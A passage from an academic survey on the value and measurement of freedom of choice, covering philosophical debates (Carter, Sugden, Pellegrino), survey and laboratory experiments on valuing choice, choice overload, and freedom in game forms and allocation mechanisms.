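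Responsibility and pressure raise a deeper problem for anyone who accepts Sen's argument about fasting. If the options people turn down partly determine what they are doing, adding an option can make what they are doing better or worse. The option to eat makes going without food a fast, and once a test is available, having a child, which used to simply happen, becomes something the parents may have to defend. Sen's argument gives a reason to consider the menu when judging an outcome, but does not imply that a larger menu makes the outcome better.

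Dworkin thought choice matters, but he placed its intrinsic value in being recognised as someone capable of making choices. A government may insult its citizens by deciding for them how to vote or whom to marry, but a shop does not insult its customers by stocking two kinds of jam instead of twenty. On this view, the importance of an option depends on what its absence would imply about the person, and none of the rules for ranking menus takes this into account.

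### Whether only particular freedoms matter

Carter's view also faces the objection that perhaps people should care about freedom of speech, religion and movement, each for its own reasons, and not about the total amount of freedom. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (a different person from Gerald) and Will Kymlicka have argued this. On their view, freedom of religion matters more than freedom to drive through a junction because religion matters more to people, and the total amount of freedom adds nothing to this explanation. The value that particular freedoms have in this way is called their specific value, which van Hees discusses in a 2010 article. In *Social freedom*, Oppenheim (2004) raises a related doubt. He thinks that one can measure particular freedoms but cannot combine the results into a measure of a person's overall freedom.

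Carter partly agrees with the objection. In the interview with Costella, he says that if a measure of freedom gives more weight to more valuable options, we learn nothing from it that we could not learn from the value of the particular freedoms. But he thinks this is a reason to measure freedom without such weights. He therefore rejects a compromise by Matthew Kramer, who starts from the physical extent of the actions open to a person and multiplies it by factors that reflect their value. Carter argues that these factors mix the value of having freedom with the value of particular freedoms. A defender of Kramer could reply that both kinds of value matter and that people want one number for the two. Carter does not object to such a number, only to calling it the amount of freedom.

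Pellegrino tries to show that Carter's view has absurd consequences. He imagines three musical or unmusical lives:

- Ludwig is a gifted pianist whose family put him at the piano before he could choose, and who cannot imagine another life.
- Franz, a peasant's son, discovers the violin late, chooses it freely and becomes an acclaimed player, though he is less gifted than Ludwig.
- Wolfgang drifts freely from one failed enterprise to another and ends up with a pointless life.

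Pellegrino thinks Franz has the best life and Wolfgang the worst, but that Carter's view ranks Franz and Wolfgang equally, and both above Ludwig. He also derives what he calls a liberal repugnant conclusion, which is that for any menu containing something valuable, some larger menu of worthless options is better overall because it contains so much freedom.

The first complaint does not apply to Carter's position as Pellegrino himself states it. Carter claims that freedom has value apart from the value of the options, so the options can have value too. If the two values are added, Franz's music can easily put him ahead of Wolfgang. The repugnant conclusion is a better objection, but it follows only if the value of freedom grows without limit. With the formula 2 − 2/n from the earlier example, the freedom in a menu is always worth less than 2, so no number of worthless options outweighs a single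 option worth 5.

Pellegrino himself proposes that freedom adds no value of its own but enables other things to have value. He compares it with pleasure. Pleasure usually makes things better, but pleasure in wrongdoing makes the wrongdoing worse, so a feature can affect the value of a whole without contributing a fixed amount. On this view, Rose's politics are worth more than Vasilij's because she could have done something else.

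One way to model this is to multiply instead of adding. Suppose Ludwig's music is worth 10, Franz's 8 and Wolfgang's ventures 0, and that a life chosen freely keeps its full value while an unchosen one keeps half. Franz then scores 8, Ludwig 5 and Wolfgang 0, which is the order Pellegrino wanted. The model differs from Carter's view when all the options are worthless. Consider one prisoner who may walk round the yard in either direction, and another whom the guards tell which way to walk. If neither direction is worth anything, Pellegrino has to say that the first prisoner is no better off. Most people would probably disagree, although he could reply that they object to the guards' bossiness rather than to the lack of choice.

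Another dispute is whether a measure of freedom can leave out preferences. Carter and Kramer (2008), in *How Changes in One's Preferences Can Affect One's Freedom*, defend the "pure negative" view, on which a person is unfree to do something if and only if the conduct or dispositions of other people prevent it, whatever that person wants. If preferences mattered, as Berlin pointed out, a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison, much as Bob adapted to the ban on medical schools.

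Dowding and van Hees (2007), in *Counterfactual Success and Negative Freedom*, argued that leaving preferences out also causes counterintuitive results, because other people react to what a person wants. Suppose a spiteful neighbour blocks the drive on evenings when the commuter wants to take the red car, but leaves it clear when the commuter prefers the train. The commuter can then regain the freedom to drive by coming to prefer the train, a result uncomfortably close to Berlin's example of the contented prisoner.

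Carter and Kramer reply by distinguishing two ways in which freedom can depend on preferences. It depends on them directly if wanting to do something is part of what it means to be free to do it, and indirectly if a person's wants lead other people to open or close an option. Carter and Kramer reject direct dependence but consider indirect dependence unavoidable and unobjectionable. This seems right about the neighbour, because the blocked drive restricts the commuter whatever the neighbour's reason for blocking it. In *Counterfactual success again*, Dowding and van Hees say they want a conception of freedom that will eventually allow comparisons between groups and societies. The example is still a problem for that purpose, because an observer has to know what people want, and how others would respond, before recording what they are free to do.

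### Opportunity without stable preferences

Sugden agrees with Carter that opportunity is valuable whatever people do with it, but he does not think anyone can measure it. In his 2003 article he argued that a measure would have to be neutral between values, and that none is, because every way of dividing up actions reflects somebody's view of which differences matter. Carter answers that the measure need only be value-free, meaning its definition contains no evaluative terms. A grid of equal units of space and time is value-free in this sense, even if someone adopted it for ethical reasons. This shows that Carter's measure is consistent with his aims, but it is unlikely to satisfy Sugden, who doubts that there is a good reason to prefer one such grid to another.

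Sugden later developed a standard that does not require a measure. His opportunity criterion, introduced in an article of that name (2004) and extended in *The Community of Advantage* (2018), evaluates institutions by the opportunities they give people. Economists usually evaluate institutions by how well they satisfy preferences, but experiments suggest that people's preferences often depend on how the options are presented, so it may be unclear which option a person prefers. Sugden argues that people still have an interest in being able to get whatever they turn out to want, when they want it, even if their wants are inconsistent.

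For one person, the criterion compares two menus only when one contains the other. Between people, it requires, roughly, that nothing should prevent a group from making a deal that its members could make using what they own and would all be willing to make.

Sugden showed, without assuming that people's preferences are consistent, that competitive markets meet this kind of standard. To see the main idea, suppose everyone can buy or sell a train ticket for 4 and a lift in a car for 6. Ann has a ticket and some cash, and Ben has a lift to offer. They consider a private swap in which Ann gives Ben the ticket and a sum of money for the lift.

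- If the sum is less than 2, Ben could do better in the market by selling the lift for 6 and buying a ticket for 4.
- If it is more than 2, Ann could do better by selling her ticket for 4 and adding 2 to buy a lift.
- If it is exactly 2, both can already make the same exchange in the market.

So whatever swap Ann and Ben consider, at least one of them already has an opportunity at least as good. If the swap does not happen, the market has not kept them from a deal that both wanted. The reasoning does not depend on what Ann or Ben prefers, or on whether they will still prefer it tomorrow. A ban on reselling tickets could fail the test.

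One objection is that inconsistent people can harm themselves. Ann might pay 2 in the morning to swap her ticket for a lift, and 2 in the evening to swap back. She ends the day with her original ticket and 4 less in cash, but by the criterion nothing has gone wrong. Sugden replies that a responsible person treats her past and future choices as her own, and that Ann got what she wanted each time. He can add that competition tends to drive down the price of such exchanges. Neither point helps much if Ann later thinks the swaps were a mistake.

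The diner who wants the burger removed from the menu raises a similar problem. She thinks a larger menu is worse for her, but it ranks higher under the criterion. Sugden can point out that she is free to book a restaurant without burgers, so a market can sell her a smaller menu. But the booking binds her only if she cannot walk out at lunchtime and eat a burger next door, and under the criterion it is better that she can.

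It also largely leaves out who starts with what. In the example, Ann can trade because she owns a ticket. Someone who owns nothing has no deals to offer, so the market can meet the criterion even when that person's only option is to walk home.

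## What experiments show about the value people place on choice

Philosophers who defend or deny the intrinsic value of choice often rely on readers' reactions to imagined people, such as Jill with her one career or Vasilij and Rose. Economists have started to collect such reactions on a large scale. Some ask people to compare menus, and others measure how much people will pay to make a choice themselves.

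### Two patients and their hospitals

In March 2021, Ferreira and colleagues surveyed 4,902 people in Brazil, China, Colombia, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Portugal, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. The samples matched each country's population by age and gender. Participants read about two identical patients, Mr Green and Mr Yellow, who each need a minor operation and four days of recovery in hospital. Each can use only the hospitals his insurance plan covers. The hospitals are rated out of 100 for staff (excluding doctors) and for comfort. Participants learned that the choice of hospital would not affect either man's health.

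Each participant compared fifteen pairs of menus, none with more than three hospitals, and answered three questions about each pair:

- Which man has more freedom of choice?
- Which hospital is best?
- All things considered, which man has the better insurance plan?

Participants could therefore say that one menu offered more freedom without having to call it better. The table gives seven of the fifteen pairs, with rounded percentages. Each hospital appears as (staff, comfort).

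| First menu | Second menu | More freedom: first / second / same | Better plan: first / second / same |
|---|---|---|---|
| (80, 80) | (60, 60) | 42 / 3 / 55 | 87 / 3 / 11 |
| (80, 75) | The same and (71, 89) | 6 / 79 / 15 | 8 / 60 / 32 |
| (69, 91), (71, 89) | The same and (70, 90) | 6 / 73 / 21 | 8 / 52 / 40 |
| (70, 90), (71, 89) | The same and (80, 75) | 7 / 75 / 18 | 10 / 60 / 31 |
| (70, 90), (71, 89) | The same and (20, 30) | 15 / 55 / 30 | 28 / 25 / 48 |
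| (80, 75), (95, 95) | The same and (71, 89) | 8 / 68 / 24 | 11 / 25 / 64 |
| (70, 70), (50, 71), (72, 65) | (81, 92) | 69 / 24 / 8 | 16 / 73 / 12 |

The first row adapts Sen's comparison of walking and hopping home, using hospitals instead of ways home. A small majority agreed with the no-choice axiom that two men with one hospital each are equally free, but 42% thought the man with the better hospital had more freedom. Hardly anyone thought the two plans were equally good. So people disagree about whether the quality of the options affects how much freedom a menu gives, but mostly agree that it affects what the menu is worth.

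The hospital rated (20, 30) corresponds to hopping when the train is available. Most participants said it added to the patient's freedom, but only a quarter said it improved his plan, and slightly more said it made the plan worse. The majority therefore rejected Jones and Sugden's principle about insignificant options, at least as a claim about freedom. The cardinality rule resolves the conflict between that principle, the principle about significant options and the no-choice axiom in the same way.

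Similarity made little difference. When the added hospital was nearly the same as two already on the menu, 73% of participants said it increased freedom, compared with 75% when it was clearly different. This seems to count against diversity rules, but the hospitals are a weaker test than the red and blue cars. Two hospitals with nearly equal ratings still have different buildings and staff, so participants may have thought of them as quite distinct.

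### Which rules the answers fit

Ferreira and colleagues worked out which answers 23 ranking rules imply for the fifteen pairs, then matched each participant to the rule that best fitted their answers, allowing for some random answers. They did this separately for the question about freedom and the question about the better plan.

| Family of rules | Freedom | Better plan |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, and rules that put number first | 68% | 16% |
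| Best option, and rules that put it first | 11% | 37% |
| Preferences a reasonable person might have | 3% | 16% |
| Other rules | 18% | 31% |

The plain cardinality rule alone fitted 38% of participants when they judged freedom, and these participants gave random answers to only about one and a half of the fifteen pairs on average. The indirect-utility rule, the economists' default, was the most common single rule for judging plans, but it fitted only 14% of participants. Answers about plans were also noisier, with about four and a half random answers per person. No single rule described a majority of participants.

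Participants don't seem to have counted just to finish the survey quickly. The fastest quarter were less likely than the others to count, and those matched to the counting family took longer on average (944 seconds, against 845 for everyone else). The order of the questions mattered somewhat, as the cardinality rule fitted 42% of those who answered the freedom question first and 34% of those who first had to name the best hospital.

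Rules based on reasonable preferences, which took up much of the theoretical literature after 1990, fitted only 3% of people's judgments of freedom but did much better on plans. This makes sense if the rules describe how much freedom is worth, but it counts against them as an account of what people ordinarily mean by having more freedom.

### Paying for freedom with a worse hospital

Ferreira and colleagues test whether people value freedom of choice intrinsically by using cases where a participant thinks one menu of hospitals offers more freedom but its best hospital is no better than the other menu's. The average participant faced about seven such cases and still called the freer menu the better plan in 48% of them. The share was 56% when the best hospitals were equally good and 27% when the freer menu's best hospital was worse.

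Ferreira and colleagues also stress that 85% of participants valued freedom intrinsically at least once. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people can pick the freer menu by accident. Someone who cares only about the best hospital but answers 30% of the questions at random, the average rate for judgments of plans, has a one in ten chance of doing so in any one case, since a third of random answers would land on that menu. The chance of it happening at least once in seven cases is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. The 48% is much stronger evidence, because accidents alone would produce only about 10%.

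Participants were also fairly consistent. Someone who thinks a plan is better for including a terrible hospital should also think it is better for including a merely poor one. In all but one of these comparisons, at least 73.5% of such participants did. Ferreira and colleagues argue that errors are more likely to hide intrinsic value than to create the appearance of it.

The design rules out several other explanations:

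- The test itself excludes a better final choice.
- Unsure tastes could explain why a participant welcomes (71, 89) next to (80, 75), since some patients may care more about comfort. They cannot explain why anyone welcomes a hospital that is worse in both respects than one already on the menu. Among the pairs where unsure tastes could not matter, participants still preferred the freer menu in 40% of the relevant cases.
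- Dislike of being overruled seems irrelevant, since both men have a plan that limits them and nobody chooses a hospital for them.

The effort of deciding is harder to assess because participants judged plans for other people and did not have to make the patients' choices themselves. If they had, they might have valued larger menus less.

Ferreira and colleagues also consider whether participants wanted extra hospitals in case one was closer to home, but argue that this is implausible for a hospital rated (20, 30). It seems harder to dismiss the possibility that participants wanted a spare hospital in case the good ones had no beds, since even a very bad hospital would be useful then. The vignette includes no information about whether hospitals might be full, so some of the 48% may reflect ordinary caution.

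The question about plans also always came last, after participants had said which man was freer. This may have led some to give freedom more weight. Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge the risk, but they wanted participants to consider both freedom and quality before making an overall judgment.

### Differences between countries

The general pattern held in all ten countries. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, Ferreira and colleagues estimated that the share of people who judge freedom by a counting rule ranges from 57% in Japan and China to 81% in Portugal. For judging plans, best-option rules were the most common family in every country, and their share ranged from 32% in China to 42% in Japan. The share for rules based on size ranged from 8% in Japan to 24% in Turkey. The average number of times a person valued freedom intrinsically ranged from 2.89 in France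 to 3.98 in Turkey.

Ferreira and colleagues call the results strikingly similar, which is fair for the order of the families, but the gap of 24 percentage points between Portugal and Japan is not small. Differences are also more pronounced when people choose for themselves. In *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, Freundt and Herz found that a preference for making one's own choices was widespread in nine countries, but with "stark differences" between them. Their results suggest a link with power distance (how far people in a society accept that power is unequally shared) but not with individualism. The link is tentative because the study covers only nine countries.

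### What people pay to keep a decision

Survey respondents can endorse freedom without giving anything up for it. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) uses a laboratory experiment to measure the monetary value people place on freedom. A participant in the role of principal starts with the right to run a project and may hand it over to another participant, the agent. Whoever holds the right picks one of two versions of the project and an effort level, which determines the chance of success. Only that person pays for the effort. The principal and the agent may prefer different versions, but they never have opposing interests in whether the project succeeds.

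The experiment has to separate the value of having the right from the money it brings. Bartling and colleagues describe how they did so in the 2013 working paper:

1. The principal states the lowest effort from the agent at which she would hand over the right. If the agent's chosen effort reaches this minimum, the agent runs the project, and otherwise she does. Her best strategy is to state the effort at which she is indifferent between keeping the right and giving it up.
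2. Each side of this indifference amounts to a lottery over money. One follows from her own choice of project and effort, and the other from the agent's.
3. Later, she values both lotteries without being told where they came from, by stating the sure sum that is worth as much to her as each lottery.

A principal who cared only about money would value the lottery she gets by keeping control and the one she gets by handing over the right equally. On average, the principals valued the lottery from handing over the right 16.7% more. For example, a principal who thinks the lottery from keeping control is worth 100 would need one worth about 117 before she was willing to let the agent decide, so control is worth about 17 to her.

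Most principals placed a positive value on control, and the average was positive in all ten versions of the game. It was higher when more money was at stake. It was also higher when the interests of principal and agent were closer, so distrust of the agent's motives does not seem to explain why principals valued control.

Better outcomes and attitudes to risk cannot explain the premium, since both affect the values that the principals place on the lotteries. Uncertainty about what the agent will do cannot explain it either, because the principal states her minimum without having to guess what the agent will do. The effort of deciding is the same whether or not she keeps the right to decide, because she picks a version and an effort level before she knows who will have that right. But the experiment cannot separate the pleasure of deciding from the dislike of having someone else decide. Because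 the project also determines the agent's pay, some principals may have enjoyed power over another person, which is different from freedom of choice.

### Choosing between equally good options

A newer experiment removes that power. In *Choosing (not) to choose*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026) first find two lotteries that a person likes equally. Lottery A pays 600 points with 25% probability and 1,600 points otherwise. Lottery B pays 600 points or X points with equal probability. Over ten rounds, the participant chooses between A and B while a computer adjusts X to find the amount that makes them equally attractive. Someone who cares only about the average payoff likes them equally when X is 2,100 points, since both lotteries then average 1,350. A more cautious person needs a larger X.

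In another ten rounds, the participant can pay a price to choose between these two lotteries, or let another, anonymous participant make the choice for free. Sometimes the price is negative, so the participant earns a bonus for choosing. The other participant receives the same payment whatever happens.

Under the indirect-utility rule, nobody should pay anything to choose between two equally good lotteries, or to avoid choosing. Among 1,422 people online:

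- 53.8% were willing to pay to choose, on average 14% of the expected value of the lottery.
- 19.1% were not willing to pay either way.
- 27.1% were willing to pay to have someone else choose, on average 9%.

The overall average was 5% in favour of choosing, but the stakes were small. Ten points were worth less than a penny, so a lottery averaging 1,350 points was worth less than £1.35, and 5% of it less than seven pence. With more money at stake, people might care less about deciding, or more, as the principals did in the earlier experiment. Freundt and colleagues obtained a similar average and spread when they repeated the experiment in a laboratory with students.

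Getting a better lottery explains little of what participants paid to be able to choose. Someone who did not value the lotteries quite equally would gain a little by choosing. For the 49% of participants whose choices were highly consistent, Freundt and colleagues estimate this gain at under 1% of the lotteries' value, but these participants paid 5.6% on average. Uncertainty about their own tastes is also an unlikely explanation for this group, because it would have made their choices between the lotteries inconsistent.

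To see whether people objected to another person deciding for them, Freundt and colleagues replaced the other participant with a coin toss. The average premium halved, though 46.7% of people were still willing to pay to choose. So about half the premium seems to depend on the other decider being a person. The rest may be a liking for choosing or a dislike of leaving the result to chance, and Freundt and colleagues say their experiment cannot separate the two. In an earlier experiment by Ferreira and others in 2020, people paid to keep the decision both when another person could take it from them and when a computer program could.

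This result is hard to reconcile with Costella's account, in which a choice between options a person likes equally expresses nothing. Either the participants were paying for something other than self-expression, or they valued a form of self-expression that her conditions leave out. Hurka's argument about having options to reject fits the result more easily, since someone who chooses lottery A has still rejected lottery B.

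The effort of deciding is very unlikely to be the only reason 27.1% of participants paid to avoid choosing, because they had just made ten choices of the same kind and could have picked either lottery without thinking. They may have wanted to avoid responsibility for a bad result, which is one of the drawbacks of choice that Gerald Dworkin lists, or they may have preferred to leave the decision to chance. The claim that people value choice for its own sake therefore needs qualifying, since more than a quarter of them seem to pay to avoid choosing.

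### When people prefer the smaller menu

Other experiments find that people prefer a smaller menu even for themselves. In 2020, Fabrice Le Lec and Benoît Tarroux reported a laboratory experiment in which people valued a menu of consumer goods less than its best item alone. This result contradicts the indirect-utility rule, as the hospital survey does, but in the opposite direction. It also violates inclusion monotonicity, which Kreps's theorem requires. The chance of a better final choice and uncertainty about one's tastes are both reasons to value a larger menu more, so neither can explain the result. Ferreira and colleagues think people may have feared making a mistake when they had more options, but the experiment does not separate this fear from the effort of deciding.

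In a 2023 working paper, Ferreira and colleagues argue that such experiments do not directly test what people think of freedom. Someone who picks the smaller menu chose it freely, so their freedom is hardly reduced overall, whereas an insurer imposes the limits on Mr Green and Mr Yellow. The argument has some force, but a person who prefers the smaller menu still thinks that the extra options are not worth having. The paper also describes a 2018 experiment by Séverine Toussaert in which more than a quarter of participants preferred to remove tempting options from their menu, as Gul and Pesendorfer's diner does.

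The best-known evidence that choice can be a burden comes from a study that the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000. They set up a tasting table in a Californian grocery shop, sometimes with 24 jams and sometimes with 6. The larger display attracted 60% of passing shoppers and the smaller one 40%. Among the shoppers who stopped, 3% of those who saw the larger display bought a jar, compared with 30% of those who saw the smaller one.

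About 2% of all passing shoppers bought jam when the display had 24 kinds, and 12% did when it had 6. Because these figures include shoppers who did not stop, the gap cannot be explained by the larger display attracting more people who had no intention of buying. The quality of the jams does not explain it either, since a larger range makes it easier to find one that the shopper likes. The shoppers may have found it hard to decide, or feared choosing the wrong jam. But the larger display also attracted more of them, so the study does not show that people would rank the smaller menu higher before they had to choose.

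Researchers then disagreed about how general choice overload is, the effect in which larger menus make people less likely to choose or less satisfied with their choice. In 2010, Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd pooled 50 experiments and found an average effect of almost zero, with large differences between studies. In 2015, Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman argued that this average hid a pattern, with overload occurring when the options are complicated to compare, the decision is difficult, people are unsure what they like, or they intend to choose rather than browse. A reanalysis by Blakeley McShane and Böckenholt in 2018 found that the effect also depends on what researchers measure, such as whether people buy anything or how satisfied they are.

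The two reviews are compatible, since an average effect near zero can combine harm in some settings with benefit in others. Neither supports a general rule that more options make people worse off. In Kreps's theorem, people who are unsure of their future tastes have a reason to want a larger menu, but they learn those tastes before choosing from it. A shopper facing 24 jams may still be unsure when choosing, which, according to Chernev and colleagues, makes a larger menu harder to use.

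The hospital survey and the jam study also differ in scale. Ferreira and colleagues offered at most three hospitals, and say their results apply to enlarging small menus. It is consistent for people to value having a second hospital to choose from and to be put off by a choice of 24 jams.

### What these results can settle

Ferreira and colleagues distinguish how people rank menus from how they ought to rank them. They think survey answers can still help show which rules are politically feasible and democratically desirable. In Britain's National Health Service, the number of hospitals a patient may choose from has varied between one and five. A government can learn from the survey that many people would approve of adding a second hospital even if no patient ever used it.

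The survey results give a reason to offer more choice, but not necessarily because choice has intrinsic value. An economist who believes that only people's preferences matter can accept every result and conclude that a second hospital is good because people prefer having one. On that view, freedom is still a means to satisfying preferences, which now include preferences for menus as well as for hospitals. Somebody who believes that freedom matters whatever people think of it would want the second hospital even if the survey had found that people did not prefer having one.

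The finding that most people judge freedom by counting options is also a limited guide to measuring it. Participants were asked who had "more freedom of choice", and counting is a natural way to answer that with two short lists side by side. Sen and Foster wanted to measure the freedom that people have reason to care about, and most participants stopped counting when they judged which plan was better. The lists also fixed what counted as one option, since each hospital was a separate item. If they had shown wards or appointment times, a participant who counted might have given a different answer about the same two insurance plans.

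## When one person's options depend on other people

The hospital survey left out other patients. If Mr Green's favourite hospital has one free bed and somebody else takes it, he has fewer options even though his insurance plan hasn't changed.

Trade raises the same difficulty. Suppose Ann owns 40 train tickets, Ben owns 40 litres of petrol, and the market price is one ticket per litre. Ann's budget set contains every combination of tickets and litres that adds up to 40 or less. But she can have 20 of each only if Ben gives up 20 litres, and if he wants to keep 30, she can get at most 10 litres. Without his cooperation, she can only keep her tickets or throw some away.

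Tadenuma and Xu (2012), in *Extensions of the Fundamental Welfare Theorems in a Non-Welfaristic Framework*, let people's menus include bundles whose availability depends on what others choose. They call a set of menus feasible if each bundle on a person's menu is available for some choices that the others could sensibly make from their own menus. By that standard, Ann's menu is her whole budget set, whereas a menu of only the bundles she can get whatever Ben does would contain little more than what she already owns.

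### What a person can bring about alone

Economists describe such situations with a game form, which lists the people involved, the actions open to each, and the outcome of every combination of actions. Adding people's preferences turns it into a game. For example, a commuter has to head for the station or the car park before learning whether the signaller is on strike, and the car park closes soon afterwards.

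| | Signaller works | Signaller strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Commuter goes to the station | Train | Hopping |
| Commuter goes to the car park | Red car | Red car |

The commuter can make sure of the red car. Going to the station only ensures that the outcome is the train or hopping, and the signaller determines which. Neither of them can bring about the train journey alone. The commuter's menu could therefore mean three things:

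- {red car}, which is all the commuter can guarantee.
- {train, red car, hopping}, which is everything that might happen.
- M1 = {train, red car} if the signaller works and {red car, hopping} if she strikes.

### The best outcome or the safest

Bervoets (2006), in *Freedom of Choice in a Social Context*, ranks game forms directly instead of reducing them to menus. He rejects keeping menus and describing their options more fully, for example as "going to the station while the signaller works", because the commuter would then be choosing the signaller's actions as well.

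He assumes that people know what they want themselves and what others can do, but not what others want. He considers two rules:

- Max ranks game forms by the best outcome that could happen.
- MaxMin takes the worst outcome that could follow from each of the person's own actions, and ranks game forms by the best of these.

If the commuter prefers the train to the red car and the red car to hopping, Max ranks the game form equal to having the train for certain, while MaxMin ranks it equal to having only the red car.

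The two rules share two axioms. The first is that if everybody has only one action, game forms rank in the same order as their outcomes. The second is that adding an action to a person's own set makes no difference if having only that action would be strictly worse than having the actions already in the set.

The rules differ over what happens when other people gain options. Under Max, this never reduces a person's freedom. Bervoets's example is a country that lifts a ban on modern medicine, so that doctors gain options and patients live longer. Under MaxMin, it never increases a person's freedom. Here the example is a walker who stays out of the forest once his neighbours may hunt there. In both cases, the person's own list of actions is unchanged. (The characterisation of each rule needs one more axiom, which moderates its view of other people's options.)

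In another of his examples, a non-smoker likes others to be able to smoke a little but hates a room full of smoke. Max ranks a restaurant with a smoking area above one that bans smoking, because the other diners might smoke in moderation. MaxMin ranks the two the other way round, because the diners might smoke heavily.

With only one person involved, both rules become the indirect-utility rule, so neither ranks M1 above M3. But when the outcome also depends on what other people do, MaxMin gives a new reason to value an option the person would rather not use. Without the car, the commuter can guarantee nothing better than hopping. The car protects them against a strike, even if they take the train on every normal day.

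Bervoets finds Max hard to defend as a measure of freedom. He also criticises both rules for looking at a single outcome and for treating other people's options as always helpful or always harmful. Freedom of speech, for example, lets people share ideas but also insult one another. He suggests adding up the values of all the outcomes instead.

Under MaxMin, a signaller who would never strike lowers the commuter's freedom as much as a militant one. Bervoets accepts this because he thinks a change in other people's preferences alone should not change a person's freedom. On Carter and Kramer's view, a signaller with no disposition to strike does not reduce the commuter's freedom. Their view seems more plausible for everyday freedom, but someone designing a constitution cannot know who will hold office, and so has a reason to side with Bervoets.

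### Knowing what will happen

A person may have many actions to choose from but little idea what each will lead to. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Predictability of Outcomes in an Interactive Setting* (2009), Bervoets suggests that this matters to freedom, and he ranks game forms by how predictable their outcomes are. He counts the different outcomes that each of a person's actions might lead to. One of his rules compares game forms by the action with the fewest possible outcomes, and the other by the action with the most. Under both rules, the game form with the lower number ranks higher. For the commuter, driving has one possible outcome and going to the station has two, so the first rule gives 1 and the second gives 2.

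Bervoets derives these rules by applying the counting theorem in reverse. All game forms in which everyone has a single action rank equally. If one other person gains a second action that produces a new outcome, predictability falls. He shows that any game form in which the person has only one action ranks equally with one in which a single other person makes all the choices. He then counts that other person's actions much as Pattanaik and Xu count options.

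Like the cardinality rule, these rules ignore what the outcomes are. Bervoets gives the example of one person who will get either 10 or 11 dollars and another who will get 100, 110, 120, 130 or 140. The first person's result is more predictable, but the second knows they will end up better off. The rules also ignore how different the outcomes are, so ending up at one of five Italian restaurants counts as less predictable than ending up at either a Chinese or a French one. A person whose only option is to hop home has a perfectly predictable journey but little freedom, so predictability is at most one part of freedom. Bervoets presents it this way and suggests combining it with the number of actions a person has.

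### Menus under a mechanism

A mechanism is a rule that asks people for their preferences and then selects an outcome. It is strategy-proof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting. Basteck and Lojkine (2026), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, define a person's menu as the outcomes they could get for themselves by changing their own report while everyone else's stays the same.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara have to share one train ticket, one red car and one blue car. Ann picks first, then Ben, and Cara gets whatever is left. Ann's menu contains all three options. Ben's menu is M2 = {red car, blue car} if Ann wants the train, and M1 = {train, red car} if she wants the blue car. Cara's menu always has one option.

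Basteck and Lojkine first compare menus by inclusion. When neither menu contains the other, they adapt the cardinality rule by counting only outcomes that could matter to the person. If Ben and Cara swap vehicles, the overall outcome changes, but Ann's menu does not grow, because she has no preference about what the others get. They say this partly answers the problem of the red and blue cars. The answer works only if nobody could prefer one colour to the other. If Ann might prefer a blue car, both cars count.

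The first theorem compares two strategy-proof mechanisms. One Pareto-dominates the other if it never gives anyone a worse outcome and sometimes gives someone a better one. Basteck and Lojkine prove that this happens exactly when each person's menu under the first mechanism always includes their menu under the second, and someone's menu is sometimes strictly larger.

For example, suppose Ann and Ben always travel together. Under one rule they take the train. Under another they take the red car if both prefer it, and otherwise the train. The second rule never makes either of them worse off. Ann's menu stays {train} when Ben prefers the train and grows to {train, red car} when he prefers the car.

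The proof relies on the fact that a strategy-proof mechanism always gives people their favourite option on their menu:

1. If the new menu includes everything on the old one, its best option is at least as good.
2. Conversely, suppose that the old menu contains an option z that the new one lacks.
3. If the person liked z best of all, they would get it under the old mechanism and something worse under the new one.
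4. So a mechanism that never leaves anyone worse off cannot remove any option from anyone's menu.

The third step assumes that any outcome could be somebody's favourite. If nobody could like hopping best, a mechanism that offers a choice between the train and the red car Pareto-dominates one that makes everyone hop, even though {train, red car} does not include {hopping}. The theorem therefore depends on allowing a preference for hopping, which Sen's example suggests we should dismiss.

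The theorem compares mechanisms over all the preferences people might have. In that comparison, a change of mechanism increases everyone's freedom exactly when it increases everyone's welfare. An economist who cares only about welfare could therefore accept the theorem without giving freedom any value of its own. The theorem does not imply that people who are well off must be free, since a citizen without a vote may always agree with the majority and so get the outcomes she wants.

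Counting gives a similar result for individuals. If Ben is equally likely to rank the three vehicles in any order, a menu of three is certain to include his favourite, a menu of two includes it with probability 2/3, and a menu of one with probability 1/3. Foster's defence of counting also relies on all orders being equally likely.

The approach also covers voting. When three people vote by majority, a voter's menu is {yes, no} if the other two disagree, and otherwise contains only the option they both support. If the others vote at random, they disagree half the time, making the voter decisive, so the voter's menu has 1.5 options on average. Basteck and Lojkine point out that the standard indices of voting power measure this chance of being decisive.

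### Freedom and power over others

Ann's choice also affects what the others get. Suppose Ben and Cara both rank the train first, the red car second and the blue car third.

| Ann takes | Ben gets | Cara gets |
|---|---|---|
| Train | Red car | Blue car |
| Red car | Train | Blue car |
| Blue car | Train | Red car |

Ann has three options on her menu, and she can bring about three different results for Ben and Cara together. Basteck and Lojkine show that these two numbers are equal whenever people cannot change their own outcome without changing somebody else's, or somebody else's without changing their own. In the example, each extra option on a person's menu therefore also gives them another way to affect other people.

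Freedom and power can conflict when a group chooses a mechanism. Under top trading cycles, each person starts with one item and points to the owner of the item they want most, and people who point in a circle exchange items. If everyone else wants Ann's item most, she can have any item, because its owner will swap with her. So each person has complete freedom when the others have certain preferences. But sometimes one person's choice can determine which of all the items another person gets. Taking turns limits this power, because one person can never switch another between more than two items, but the order of turns fixes in advance who has more freedom.

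Basteck and Lojkine prove that, with four or more people, no mechanism can combine the advantages of both methods if it is also efficient and prevents groups from gaining by misreporting together. People choosing such a mechanism therefore have to decide whether it matters more that everyone has a chance of complete freedom or that nobody has much power over anyone else.

### When options are scarce

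Taking turns cannot enlarge Ben's menu without shrinking Ann's. In *Individual Freedom of Choice in a Social Setting*, Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy (1996) apply this idea to freedom rankings by requiring that reallocating a fixed stock of options never raise everyone's freedom. They conclude that menus must then be ranked by the sum of the weights attached to their options.

Such sums meet the condition. Suppose the train has weight 4, the red car 3, the blue car 2 and hopping 1. If Ann has M1 and Ben has {blue car, hopping}, their scores are 7 and 3. The total is 10 however they divide the four options, so any gain for one is an equal loss for the other.

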